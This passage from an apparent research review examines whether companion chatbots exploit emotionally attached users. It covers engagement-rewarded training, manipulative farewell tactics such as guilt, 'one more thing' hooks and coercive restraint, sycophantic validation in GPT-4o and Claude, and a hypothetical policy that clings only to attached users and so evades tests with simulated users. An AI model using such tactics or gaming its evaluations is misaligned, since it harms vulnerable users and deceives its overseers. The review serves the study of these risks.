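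Grief of this kind is strong evidence of attachment but weaker evidence of dependence, and it does not by itself show that the relationship was bad for anyone. People also mourn friends and dogs that made their lives better. To tell dependence from ordinary grief, researchers would need to know how users were coping some weeks later, and whether they could sleep, work and see friends in the meantime. Public protests don't provide this information, because they leave out users who were little affected. Kirk and colleagues describe the reports of distress as circumstantial. Their own trial measured sadness at a planned ending after four weeks, a much smaller loss than suddenly losing a companion of two years.

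### How relief after each chat can coexist with more loneliness

People who talked to Jessie for a week felt less lonely after every daily chat, while French adults who had daily personal conversations for a month ended up lonelier. Differences between the chatbots or the participants might explain these opposite results, but the timing of the measurements may be enough. In the UK trial, the same people talking to the same chatbots felt better immediately after a warm conversation but were no healthier at the end of the month.

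One possibility is that the relief is real but short, while any cost is small and lasts all day. Suppose a chat lowers a person's loneliness by 6 points for two hours. Averaged over 16 waking hours, that is a benefit of

6 × 2 ÷ 16 = 0.75 points.

Suppose the habit also leads the person to see friends slightly less, which raises their loneliness by 1 point throughout the day. On balance, they are 0.25 points lonelier. These numbers are invented, but they show how loneliness could be much lower every time it is measured just after a chat, yet slightly higher on a questionnaire at the end of the month.

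If repeated use does harm by reducing human contact, the harm should depend on how much contact a person has and how much of it the chatbot replaces. Five to ten minutes a day with the UK chatbot may have been too little to displace any, which would fit its lack of effect on social health. The French participants did see less of other people. Someone who already eats every dinner alone might get the two hours of relief while losing almost no human contact, as the older adults in New York perhaps did. The survey of Character.AI users is a reason for doubt, since companionship with a chatbot did not seem to make up for having few confidants, but a single survey cannot settle this.

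If personal conversations instead make people lonelier by keeping them brooding on their problems, isolated people would suffer too, and the subject of the conversation would matter more than its length. UK participants who discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. This difference fits brooding better than displacement, because both groups spent about the same time with the chatbot.

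A trial could separate displacement from brooding by randomly assigning both isolated and well-connected adults to personal conversations with a chatbot, equally long conversations about something else, or no chatbot. For several months, researchers would ask participants on their phones at random moments how lonely they feel and whom they are with. If displacement is the cause, well-connected people in both chatbot groups should spend less time with others and become lonelier. If brooding is the cause, loneliness should increase only in the personal-conversation group, including among people who had no company to lose.

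## Do engagement-driven chatbots already exploit attachment?

The UK trials showed that a chatbot's manner can make people more attached to it, but the researchers chose that manner themselves. Commercial chatbots are accused of having learned to exploit attached users through training for engagement. For this to be true, the chatbots must behave manipulatively, the behaviour must affect people, and training for engagement must have caused the behaviour. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

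### Chai's reward for keeping users talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for making chatbots more engaging, developed by Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai. The company started from 50 million partial conversations on the app. For each reply, the data included how many more messages the user sent, whether the user asked for a different reply and, if the user gave one, a star rating, which the app requests for 5 percent of replies. Users leave the other signals without being asked, so the company did not have to pay people to rank replies.

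The researchers used the data to train a reward model, which estimates how likely a reply is to keep the user engaged. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages and did not ask for a replacement. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and showed only the one the reward model scored highest.

The chatbot itself, a version of the open model GPT-J trained further on novels, stayed the same. Choosing among drafts still changes the policy that users encounter. Take the companion from the earlier calculation, which answers 5 percent of farewells with a "one more thing" hook. If it drafts four replies and the reward model always prefers a hook, the chance that the user gets one is

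1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19.

With 16 drafts, the chance rises to about 0.56. So selection can make a rare habit common, but it cannot produce a reply that the chatbot never drafts. Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes what the chatbot drafts.

Irvine and colleagues tested the method on Chai's users by comparing the chatbot with and without a reward model. The reward model made conversations up to 70 percent longer on average. In a separate test, new users kept the same system for 30 days, and the best reward model increased the share still active on day 30 by a relative 30.3 percent. If 10 percent of users had stayed without the reward model, for example, about 13 percent would have stayed with it.

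A reward model that predicted only whether the conversation would continue made conversations 23.6 percent longer and improved retention by 12.1 percent. One that predicted only whether the user would accept the reply made conversations just 3.6 percent longer but improved retention by 24.7 percent. Combining the two improved retention the most. Avoiding replies that people disliked did more for retention than prolonging each chat, which gives some support to the argument that companies want lasting customers.

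These figures are good evidence that a company can raise engagement by rewarding it, but we can't tell from them whether the winning replies were funnier, more coherent or needier. Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to attachment. For example, conversations became 3 percent shorter when the researchers delayed replies by one second.

Irvine and colleagues released their data and models, and planned a "data fly-wheel" in which they would use new conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn. This would go beyond selecting among the chatbot's responses to training the chatbot itself. But GPT-J is far weaker than current models, and a description of Chai's system in 2023 is a poor guide to how the company builds its chatbots now.

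### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

In 2025, De Freitas and colleagues examined how six apps, including Chai, reply when users say goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye at all instead of just closing the app. In data from three chatbots, 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations contained a farewell, and the share passed half in some groups of very long conversations. An app therefore often gets a clear signal that a user is about to leave, particularly from its most engaged users.

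The researchers then had their simulated user say goodbye 200 times to each app. They judged 59 percent of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57 percent of Talkie's, 31 percent of Replika's, 26.5 percent of Character.AI's and 13.5 percent of Chai's. The average across these five apps was 37.4 percent. Flourish, a mental wellness app, sent no manipulative replies.

The manipulative replies used six tactics. To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Participants then picked one of three ready-made farewells and received either a plain goodbye or a reply that used one of five tactics. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to quit such an app.

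| Reply to the farewell | What it does | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages from the user | Intention to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
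| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user would miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | Describes holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral reply | Lets the user go | – | 0.23 | 46 |

(The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic.)

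All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The "one more thing" hook, which plays on the fear of missing out, worked by far the best. People who received it stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a plain goodbye. The paper's headline figure is that manipulative farewells increased engagement up to 14 times, which is so high partly because hardly anyone kept talking after a plain goodbye.

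Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words for every tactic, but not the extra time, probably because angry people sent a short retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects.

The experiment is limited as a test of whether these messages override a wish to leave, because the participants had not decided to go. The researchers told them to say goodbye, then told them they could keep chatting for as long as they wanted. They lost little by asking what the "one more thing" was. Someone who needs to sleep before an early shift might be harder to keep in the conversation, or might lose more by staying.

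### Fifteen minutes is too short for attachment

The message "I exist solely for you, remember?" appealed to a shared history that participants did not have, since they had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier. One participant replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Of the five tactics, this one produced the fewest further messages, and it also seems to have made people less curious about what the chatbot would say next.

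The sentence might be much more effective, as De Freitas predicts, on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. It might also be less effective if they have heard it many times. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether longer acquaintance matters by giving 1,160 people either 5 or 15 minutes with the chatbot before the farewell. The hook worked equally well in both groups. But ten extra minutes are hardly enough to form a bond, and the researchers tested only the hook, which can work through curiosity alone.

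Some people seemed to feel they owed the chatbot something. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell. In three quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 percent the user was polite about it. Even after the plea "I need you!", more than half of those who replied did so politely. When the chatbot asked, "Don't I matter to you at all?", one participant answered, "You have been more than enough." This resembles the caregiving De Freitas describes in users of companion apps, but it may also be ordinary politeness that people show machines out of habit.

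The farewell experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can briefly keep people talking even when they have no attachment to it. So manipulative farewells are a concern for everyone who uses these apps, but their success isn't evidence that they exploit attachment.

### Why the apps send these replies

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative replies come from optimizing the models, from developers' instructions or from side effects of fine-tuning. The differences between apps fit more than one explanation. Flourish gave no manipulative replies, as one would expect if commercial incentives cause them. It had no advertising, sold no extras and operates as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. But Flourish also presents its chatbot as a wellness coach, and a chatbot in that role has little reason to act out grabbing a user by the arm, however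 it was trained.

Chai's results are only weak evidence against the view that engagement rewards are to blame. Chai had published a method that favours replies after which users keep talking, yet its rate was the lowest of the five commercial apps. However, the other four may reward engagement more heavily, and Chai may have changed its method.

Role-play probably explains some of the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may be written to be possessive. Engagement could still contribute. If an app promotes the characters people talk to most, possessive ones may spread without any change to the underlying model.

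### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest account of training gone wrong concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

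OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Say that a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight *w* relative to the main signal, the flattering reply earns more reward when

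6 + 9*w* > 8 + 5*w*,

which is true for any *w* above 0.5. Below that weight, training favours candour. A developer who raises the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 might expect a slightly more likeable chatbot and get one that has switched to flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release also failed to stop the problem. Automated tests generally looked good, and in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy and did not yet include OpenAI's research on emotional reliance. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". User approval had been a reward in training, and it then became a reason to release the result.

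This evidence about cause is unusually direct because it comes from the company that trained the model. But it is a preliminary assessment of several simultaneous changes, and OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also concerns flattery, and although OpenAI named emotional over-reliance as a risk, it gave no evidence that the update had made anyone more attached to ChatGPT or had treated attached users differently. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases.

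### Vulnerable and attached users of Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often attached people turn up in ordinary use of a general assistant. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Language models rated the conversations so researchers did not have to read them. In a check on 50 conversations, the ratings matched a person's exactly about three quarters of the time and were almost always within one level on a four-level scale.

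The study mainly examined "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not really their own, or to actions that do not fit their values. For example, a user might ask whether their partner is a narcissist and get a confident yes. The researchers also rated conditions that might make such outcomes more likely, including attachment and vulnerability. They used "vulnerability" to mean distressing circumstances such as a mental health crisis, a major loss or social isolation, so it covers more than loneliness.

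According to Anthropic's summary of the research, severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations and moderate vulnerability in about 1 in 55. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 and mild attachment in about 1 in 150. To illustrate scale, Sharma and colleagues use a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At that size, severe attachment would appear in about 83,000 conversations a day. These figures count conversations rather than users, and one devoted user may account for dozens.

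Attached users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Most were attached to the AI system itself rather than to a character they had invented. Claude did not remember the relationship from one conversation to the next on its own, so some users wrote "memory files" with anniversaries and shared history to restore it each time. Others panicked at technical glitches or cried when Claude used clinical language. Some told Claude that they were using it as a crutch.

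In one group of conversations, users saw themselves as awakening a conscious being, and Claude frequently went along with it. The summary of this group includes the line "without ChronΩ I am an NPC", which is illustrative wording rather than an exact quotation. It means that without this user, the chatbot would be only a background character in a game. Here a general assistant strengthened users' belief that it had a mind and their sense of being needed. A plea for care depends on both. There is no sign that anyone trained it to do this.

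Developers who train chatbots to win users' approval might encourage replies that mislead people. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

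The study does not report ratings for attached or vulnerable users, so it does not show whether the same is true of attachment. Attachment was more common in potentially disempowering conversations, and those conversations had higher ratings, but that does not mean attached users gave higher ratings. For example, people who dread losing their companion may be quick to press thumbs-down when a conversation reaches its length limit.

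Training depends less on attached users' average rating than on which replies they prefer. Suppose they give Claude a thumbs-up 90 percent of the time when it is affectionate and 40 percent of the time when it is clinical. Their ratings would push training towards affection even if their average were lower than everyone else's. To detect this, researchers would need to know how the same users would have rated a different reply, which Sharma and colleagues say their data cannot show.

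Developers often reward a chatbot with the scores of a preference model, which predicts what people will prefer, instead of using raw ratings. To test one of Anthropic's preference models, the researchers wrote 360 conversations that invited disempowering replies, had Claude draft up to 32 replies to each, and let the model choose the best. Chai used the same kind of selection. It did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so the preference model did not simply reproduce the pattern in users' ratings, but it did not correct it either. The test conversations concerned beliefs, judgments and decisions, and some featured vulnerable users, but none was designed to test attachment.

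Anthropic argues that the users in these conversations "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for verdicts and instructions and Claude provides them. This fairly describes most of the patterns and distinguishes them from a companion chatbot that begs a departing user to stay. But social reward hacking does not require the chatbot to take the initiative, because one that learns to give people whatever they approve of can work against their interests while doing what they ask.

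### How chatbots respond to users who feel close to them

Minh Duc Chu, who led the study of Reddit screenshots, also led *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026). It compared how three chatbots respond to people in distress, using about 47,000 turns of conversation. Some came from transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and the rest came from a four-week study in which 110 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 once a week.

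A language model sorted each user message into one of five types, such as distress or a request for help, and each reply into one of seven, such as advice, follow-up questions or emotional validation. The researchers then applied *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from observed behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The result is an estimate of

π(*a* | *s*),

the probability that the chatbot gives a reply of type *a* to a message of type *s*.

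If a chatbot often gives advice, the method infers that advice has a high "reward", whether the advice came from training, written instructions or a safety filter. Chu and colleagues therefore say that their estimates describe how the systems respond, not why, and do not identify a company's training objective.

When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to offer advice or practical help, and 25 points more likely than Character.AI. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, while Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because its transcripts came from many characters.

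Some replies also varied with how close people felt to the chatbot. When something upsetting had happened to users, Replika gave advice 28 percentage points more often to those with a strong bond than to those with a weak one, and Character.AI gave emotional validation 22 points more often to those with a strong bond. When people asked for help, GPT-4.1 expressed more care and gave less advice to those with a strong bond. Chu and colleagues call this "accommodation" and treat it as a possible risk.

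These comparisons are exploratory, and the samples are small, with only 12 Replika conversations from users with a weak bond. All five differences between groups of users that passed the researchers' strictest statistical test concerned the topic of conversation rather than the bond. People who feel close to a chatbot may also tell it different things, which would change its replies even if the chatbot took no account of the bond. Extra advice or validation is not exploitation in itself, since a good friend might do the same.

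GPT-4.1 changed over the four weeks in ways that are hard to reconcile with a policy that maximizes engagement. When users were in inner distress, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The chatbot increasingly set limits or referred people to outside help, which tends to end a conversation. Chu and colleagues see this as disengagement from people who need support, and it may well be a fault. However, GPT-4.1 is a general model and the researchers ran it with minimal instructions, so a companion app could behave quite differently over a month.

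### How strong each piece of evidence is

The table grades each item on the three parts of the charge.

| Evidence | Manipulative behaviour observed? | Effect on people shown? | Cause in training shown? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chai's reward model (Irvine and colleagues) | No, the tests measured use and not what the replies said | Yes, longer conversations and better retention | Yes for engagement, through selection among drafts |
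| Farewells (De Freitas and colleagues) | Yes, in five of six apps | Yes, but brief, and in people who had just met the chatbot | No |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Yes, flattery and harmful validation | Approval only | Partly, in the company's early assessment |
| Claude conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | Some harmful validation, mostly at users' request | Signs of false beliefs and regret, without a comparison group | No |
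| Response policies (Chu and colleagues) | No, only differences in style | No | No |

Companion apps already send manipulative messages when an attached user would be most vulnerable to them, and such messages work even on people new to the chatbot. Rewarding chatbots for engagement does increase engagement, and rewarding them for user approval probably helped make one widely used chatbot harmfully agreeable. None of this evidence shows, within a single product, that rewarding engagement taught a chatbot a tactic that then kept an attached user from leaving. Experiments have shown that training can produce manipulation, but they used simulated users who rewarded it.

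## What standard simulated users leave out

Ordinary simulated users have a task, such as changing a flight or finishing an essay, and they leave when it is done. Most are not designed to reward manipulation, so a developer who tests a companion app on them may find no sign of exploitation even if the app exploits people who are attached to it every day.

### What an attached person brings to a conversation

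Standard simulated users have a task, but not the unmet need for company that can bring someone back to the same companion every evening after work. Sharma and colleagues describe attached users of Claude who wrote things like "I've been waiting a week" and said that the exchanges helped them get through work. A simulated user can't wait for the next conversation because it doesn't exist between conversations.

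A real user also remembers last night's conversation, and the bond persists from one session to the next. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), language models played both sides of 23,400 conversations. In some, the assistant received five facts about the user, supposedly from earlier sessions, but the simulated user did not know the assistant had them. When the assistants began to mention these facts in the second exchange, 12.8 percent of the simulated users' messages asked how the assistant knew. Someone who had talked to a companion chatbot for a year would expect it to know where they work.

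A simulated user loses nothing by leaving a conversation. In the experiments in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), most simulated users could end a conversation from the fourth turn by producing a special marker, and the program stopped any conversation still running after the tenth turn. A person who logs off may be alone at home, and may also believe that the companion will suffer. The instructions for a standard simulated user do not include that belief.

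Finally, strongly attached people are rare and differ sharply from the average. Some of the romantic relationships that Sharma and colleagues describe ran to 200 exchanges or more, with phrases such as "you are my oxygen". *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) limited its simulated conversations to five exchanges because 91 percent of the conversations in a large public collection of chatbot logs are no longer than that. That limit is sensible for studying typical use, but attached people are probably overrepresented in the longer 9 percent.

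Other sensible choices have the same effect. Yan and colleagues took their opening messages from a test of whether assistants encourage intimacy and dependence, but removed those that assumed a relationship with an AI, so that every message would suit every simulated user. As a result, even a study of how users come to see a mind in a chatbot included no conversations that started from an existing relationship.

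### Two policies with the same score

Suh and colleagues describe the user as the *transition function* of a chatbot's environment, meaning the rule that determines what happens after each reply. For a real person, this rule can be written as

P(next message | conversation so far, reply, attachment),

the probability of each possible next message given the three things after the bar. A standard simulated user follows a simpler rule,

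P(next message | conversation so far, reply).

Suppose two policies, A and B, reply identically unless the user shows signs of attachment, such as saying they have waited all day to talk. In that case, only B becomes clingy. Because a standard simulated user never shows such signs and reacts the same way to the same replies, its conversations with A and B are identical.

The two policies therefore produce the same conversations with the same probabilities. Any score calculated from those conversations must also be the same on average, whether it is a message count, a rating from the simulated user or the result of a second model's check for manipulation. A better judge would not help, because the transcripts contain no manipulation.

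Suppose a developer is comparing two policies for a chatbot, and 5 percent of its users are attached to it. Under policy A, every user sends 20 messages a day. Under policy B, the chatbot treats the other 95 percent normally but acts clingy with the attached users, who then send 60 messages a day.

| | Other users (95%) | Attached users (5%) | Real average | Average with simulated users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
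| Policy A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Policy B | 20 | 60 | 22 | 20 |

The real average under policy B is

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 22.

More generally, if a share *p* of users is attached and clinging adds *d* messages a day for each of them, the average rises by *p* × *d*. Among standard simulated users *p* is zero, so the average stays the same however large *d* is.

Training a chatbot only on such users has the advantage of not rewarding it for clinging to attached people. But companies also learn from real use. A developer who compares the two policies on real customers will find that policy B brings in 10 percent more messages, and may choose it without knowing why it does better. If the developer then runs a safety test with standard simulated users, policy B will pass, because the test leaves out the only people it treats differently.

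Some simulated users mention being lonely because loneliness is part of their assigned persona, but they respond to a plea as any other simulated user would. With these users, the transcripts of the two policies differ, and a careful reader could find the pleas. The engagement figures would still be misleading, because pleading with a lonely persona would bring in no more messages than pleading with any other.

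The argument applies only to selective behaviour. Standard simulated users can expose a chatbot that pleads with everyone, as the GPT-4o-written users did in the farewell audit. Real policies may also be less tidy than policy B. If it clung in 1 percent of ordinary conversations as well, the chance of seeing this at least once in 300 simulated conversations would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Someone would still have to recognise one odd reply among 300 conversations as a sign of what attached users get every night.

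### Twenty sessions compared with one

A simulated user could start out lonely and still miss the problem, because attachment takes time to grow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attachment starts at 0 and grows by 0.05 per session in a lonely user and by 0.01 in anyone else. The chance that a user stays after a plea is

0.1 + 0.6 × attachment.

After 20 sessions, the lonely user's attachment is 1.0 and the other user's is 0.2. Their chances of staying are 0.70 and 0.22. If the developer resets the simulated user after every session, its attachment never rises above 0.05 and its chance of staying never exceeds

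0.1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.13.

The reset can even reverse what training favours. Say that a successful plea brings in five more messages, while a failed one annoys the user and costs one. If *q* is the chance that the user stays, pleading pays when

5*q* − (1 − *q*) > 0,

which means when *q* is above one sixth, or about 0.17. Pleading never pays with the simulated user, so training would remove it. With real people in this example it would start to pay after three sessions for lonely users and after 12 for the others. A developer could correctly report that pleas reduce engagement in simulation, and be wrong about nearly every regular customer.

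Running the same simulated user through 20 sessions solves this only if its attachment grows at a realistic rate. In the UK trial, most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, unlike the steady growth in the example. It is unclear which pattern a developer should simulate.

### Simulated users are too polite and too easy to help

The formal argument would hold even for a simulator that imitated the average person perfectly, and existing simulators are some way from doing that. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 31 simulators on τ-bench, a widely used test in which a chatbot acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. They also had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent.

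When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0 percent of its messages were polite and only 1.0 percent were short. For people, the figures were 15.3 percent and 29.0 percent. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and to try another approach when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to call something ridiculous. This made the job easier for the agent, which completed up to 77.8 percent of tasks with simulated customers and 63.6 percent with people.

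The researchers also combined the customers' behaviour, the agent's success rate and the ratings into a score out of 100 for similarity to real users. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Writing a better persona did not help in a small test of 50 tasks. A prompt based on the study's findings made some habits more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

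Simulated ratings were too favourable as well. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the people who had taken part in them, and it gave the agent higher scores than they did for humanlikeness and willingness to use it again. Engagement metrics measure something close to willingness to return, so a developer who relied on simulated ratings would overestimate a chatbot's appeal even for ordinary tasks.

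Liu and colleagues found similar patterns across a wider range of subjects. They compared conversations from seven simulation methods with 1,000 real ones in 16 areas, including 62 about mental health. Simulated users gave much more positive feedback, expressed more joy and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans. Most were also much wordier. GPT-5.2 with a persona suited to the task wrote about 2,100 words per conversation, compared with about 150 for real users.

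Simulated users disclose so much that they can look attached when they are not. Among real people, a long, personal message may be a sign that someone has come to trust the chatbot, but simulated users write such messages in their first conversation. A policy trained on these users could learn that personal disclosure is a poor predictor of whether someone will stay, and a tester could mistake the disclosure for evidence that the test includes attached users.

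Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended social interaction. The gap of 14 percentage points in task success has no counterpart in a conversation without a task. The simulated users' politeness probably does extend to tests of companion apps, since the same models would play the users and they were polite in many kinds of task. But politeness could bias a test of needy farewells in either direction. A polite simulated user might stay to be kind, or might thank the companion and leave. It would also be less likely than a person to call the companion clingy, so the test could miss people who resist manipulation as well as those who give in.

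### Averages hide the people who are missing

One possible solution is to make simulated users more realistic in general. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure progress in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks, with 5,000 real conversations for each. A language model described the user's behavior in every conversation, such as how they made requests and gave feedback, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers then compared the share of real conversations in each group, *P*, with the share of simulated ones, *Q*.

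Their main measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*),

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and the sums cover all the groups. It is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. The best simulators scored about 0.25 on coding and 0.41 on writing. Two sets of real users scored 0.03 and 0.02, so even the best simulators were much further from real people than real people were from each other. An analysis of one of the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on coding found that it missed terse and businesslike users and invented gratitude, greetings and farewells.

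A simulator could score well on this measure and still leave out attached users. If it reproduced everyone else perfectly but omitted a group that makes up a small share *p* of real users, the divergence would be about 0.35 × *p*, using natural logarithms. For the attached 5 percent, that is roughly 0.02, about the same as the divergence between two sets of real users. The simulator would seem to have closed the gap while lacking everyone whom policy B exploits.

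Checking whether simulated users sound human has the same weakness, because a simulated user can sound exactly like a person who has no attachment to the chatbot, which is how most people sound. In *TRACER* (2026), people who saw a real and a simulated dialogue side by side identified the real one over 98 percent of the time when a general language model played the user. When the simulator was TRACER-7B, a model trained for the purpose, they did no better than chance, at 49.5 percent. Progress is less complete on other tests. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that real conversations still lead the simulator UserLM-2.0 by 28.2 percent on naturalness.

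*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) shows how an average can hide a larger error for one group. The researchers had people in four countries do shopping tasks from τ-bench and compared the agent's success rate with its rate for simulated customers at each level of difficulty. For American participants, the two rates differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulation was less accurate for the group with whom the agent also succeeded less often. The study concerns dialect and shopping, but nothing about attachment makes a similar failure less likely, and developers can't check for one unless they know which users are attached to the chatbot.

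Testing with several simulators can still miss some kinds of users. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent's success rate varied by almost 9 points depending on which model played the customer, which is a good reason to use more than one. Mehri and colleagues got closer to real behaviour by mixing simulators that behave differently, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. But they also found that many simulators behave much like one another, so tests with five of them may find no problems only because all five leave out the same users.

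### The choice of simulator changes what a chatbot learns

Flawed simulated users can distort training as well as tests. Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person. Another was the same model after training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Other language models judged the conversations and supplied the reward.

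After the assistant practised with the role-playing model, the judges' score for its conversations with that same simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The researchers then had 283 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with pairs of assistants and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages to the untrained one 58.1 percent of the time.

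An improvement seen with simulated users can therefore disappear with real people, and the same could happen to an improvement in safety. If training against simulated users reduces how many manipulative replies those users receive, the developer still has to check whether people attached to the chatbot also receive fewer.

The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks. In an automated test based on real requests, practising with the simulator trained on real messages gave an advantage of 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 11.8 in role-playing, but no significant advantage in mathematics or coding. Companion chats are much more like role-play than coding, so the choice of simulated user probably matters at least as much for them.

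Training on real messages is an improvement, but a simulator can learn only from its data. The logs in this study came from conversations with OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. The simulator's input was the user's goal and the current conversation, with no record of how long the person had been using the chatbot. Even if some people in the logs were deeply attached, the simulator could not learn how their responses changed as the attachment grew. Data from a companion app would include more attached people, but developers would also have to link each person's conversations over months, which raises privacy problems.

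### Reliance and responses to the chatbot's manner

Customer service and writing are far from emotional dependence. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, came somewhat closer by trying to reproduce an experiment on reliance. In the original, 50 people saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's", and had to decide whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up. The published results give the share who relied on the AI for each of five subject areas at three levels of certainty, 15 figures in all.

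Wang and Hu put the same questions to language models. In their more controlled test, the most accurate model differed from people by 22.5 percentage points on average. For example, people relied on confident answers about college mathematics 90.1 percent of the time, but the model did so 43.2 percent of the time. The models also differed greatly from one another. In a separate test, one always looked the answer up, while another nearly always relied on confident answers.

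The same model also misjudged how people's reliance on AI differs between subjects, with an average error of 8.3 points. Wang and Hu calculate that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points. Assuming that the subject makes no difference gives an error of 4.6 points, so for this purpose the simulation was worse than no simulation.

Adding varied personas brought one model's overall level closer to people's but made its differences between subjects less accurate. So a developer who adjusts simulated users until their average reliance looks right could make them worse at showing who relies too much, or when.

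This is one small human study of trivia questions. Wang and Hu tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters, none of them among the most capable, and newer models may do better. Deciding whether to look up an answer is also very different from needing a chatbot to fall asleep. But reliance on a factual answer should be easier to simulate than emotional dependence, because it involves a single decision and no shared history. The failure is therefore a reason to require direct evidence that simulated users can reproduce emotional dependence before trusting them to study it.

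To detect exploitation, simulated users must also react to a chatbot's behaviour as people do. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulations with results from 290 people in the same scenarios. Some involved negotiating a salary with an AI hiring manager, and in others the AI had a reason to hide information. In the simulations, the user's assigned personality strongly affected the outcome. With people, the AI's features mattered much more, above all whether it showed its reasoning. If this holds for companion apps, simulated users will understate how much a chatbot's manner affects people.

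Yan and colleagues' results from conversations closer to companionship are consistent with this. They counted how often simulated users treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking what it thought or confiding in it. Instructing the assistant to be sycophantic raised that rate by only 1 percentage point, although the assistant spoke as if it had a mind far more often. In the UK trial, by contrast, using a warmer chatbot for a month made people rate AI assistants as seeming more conscious.

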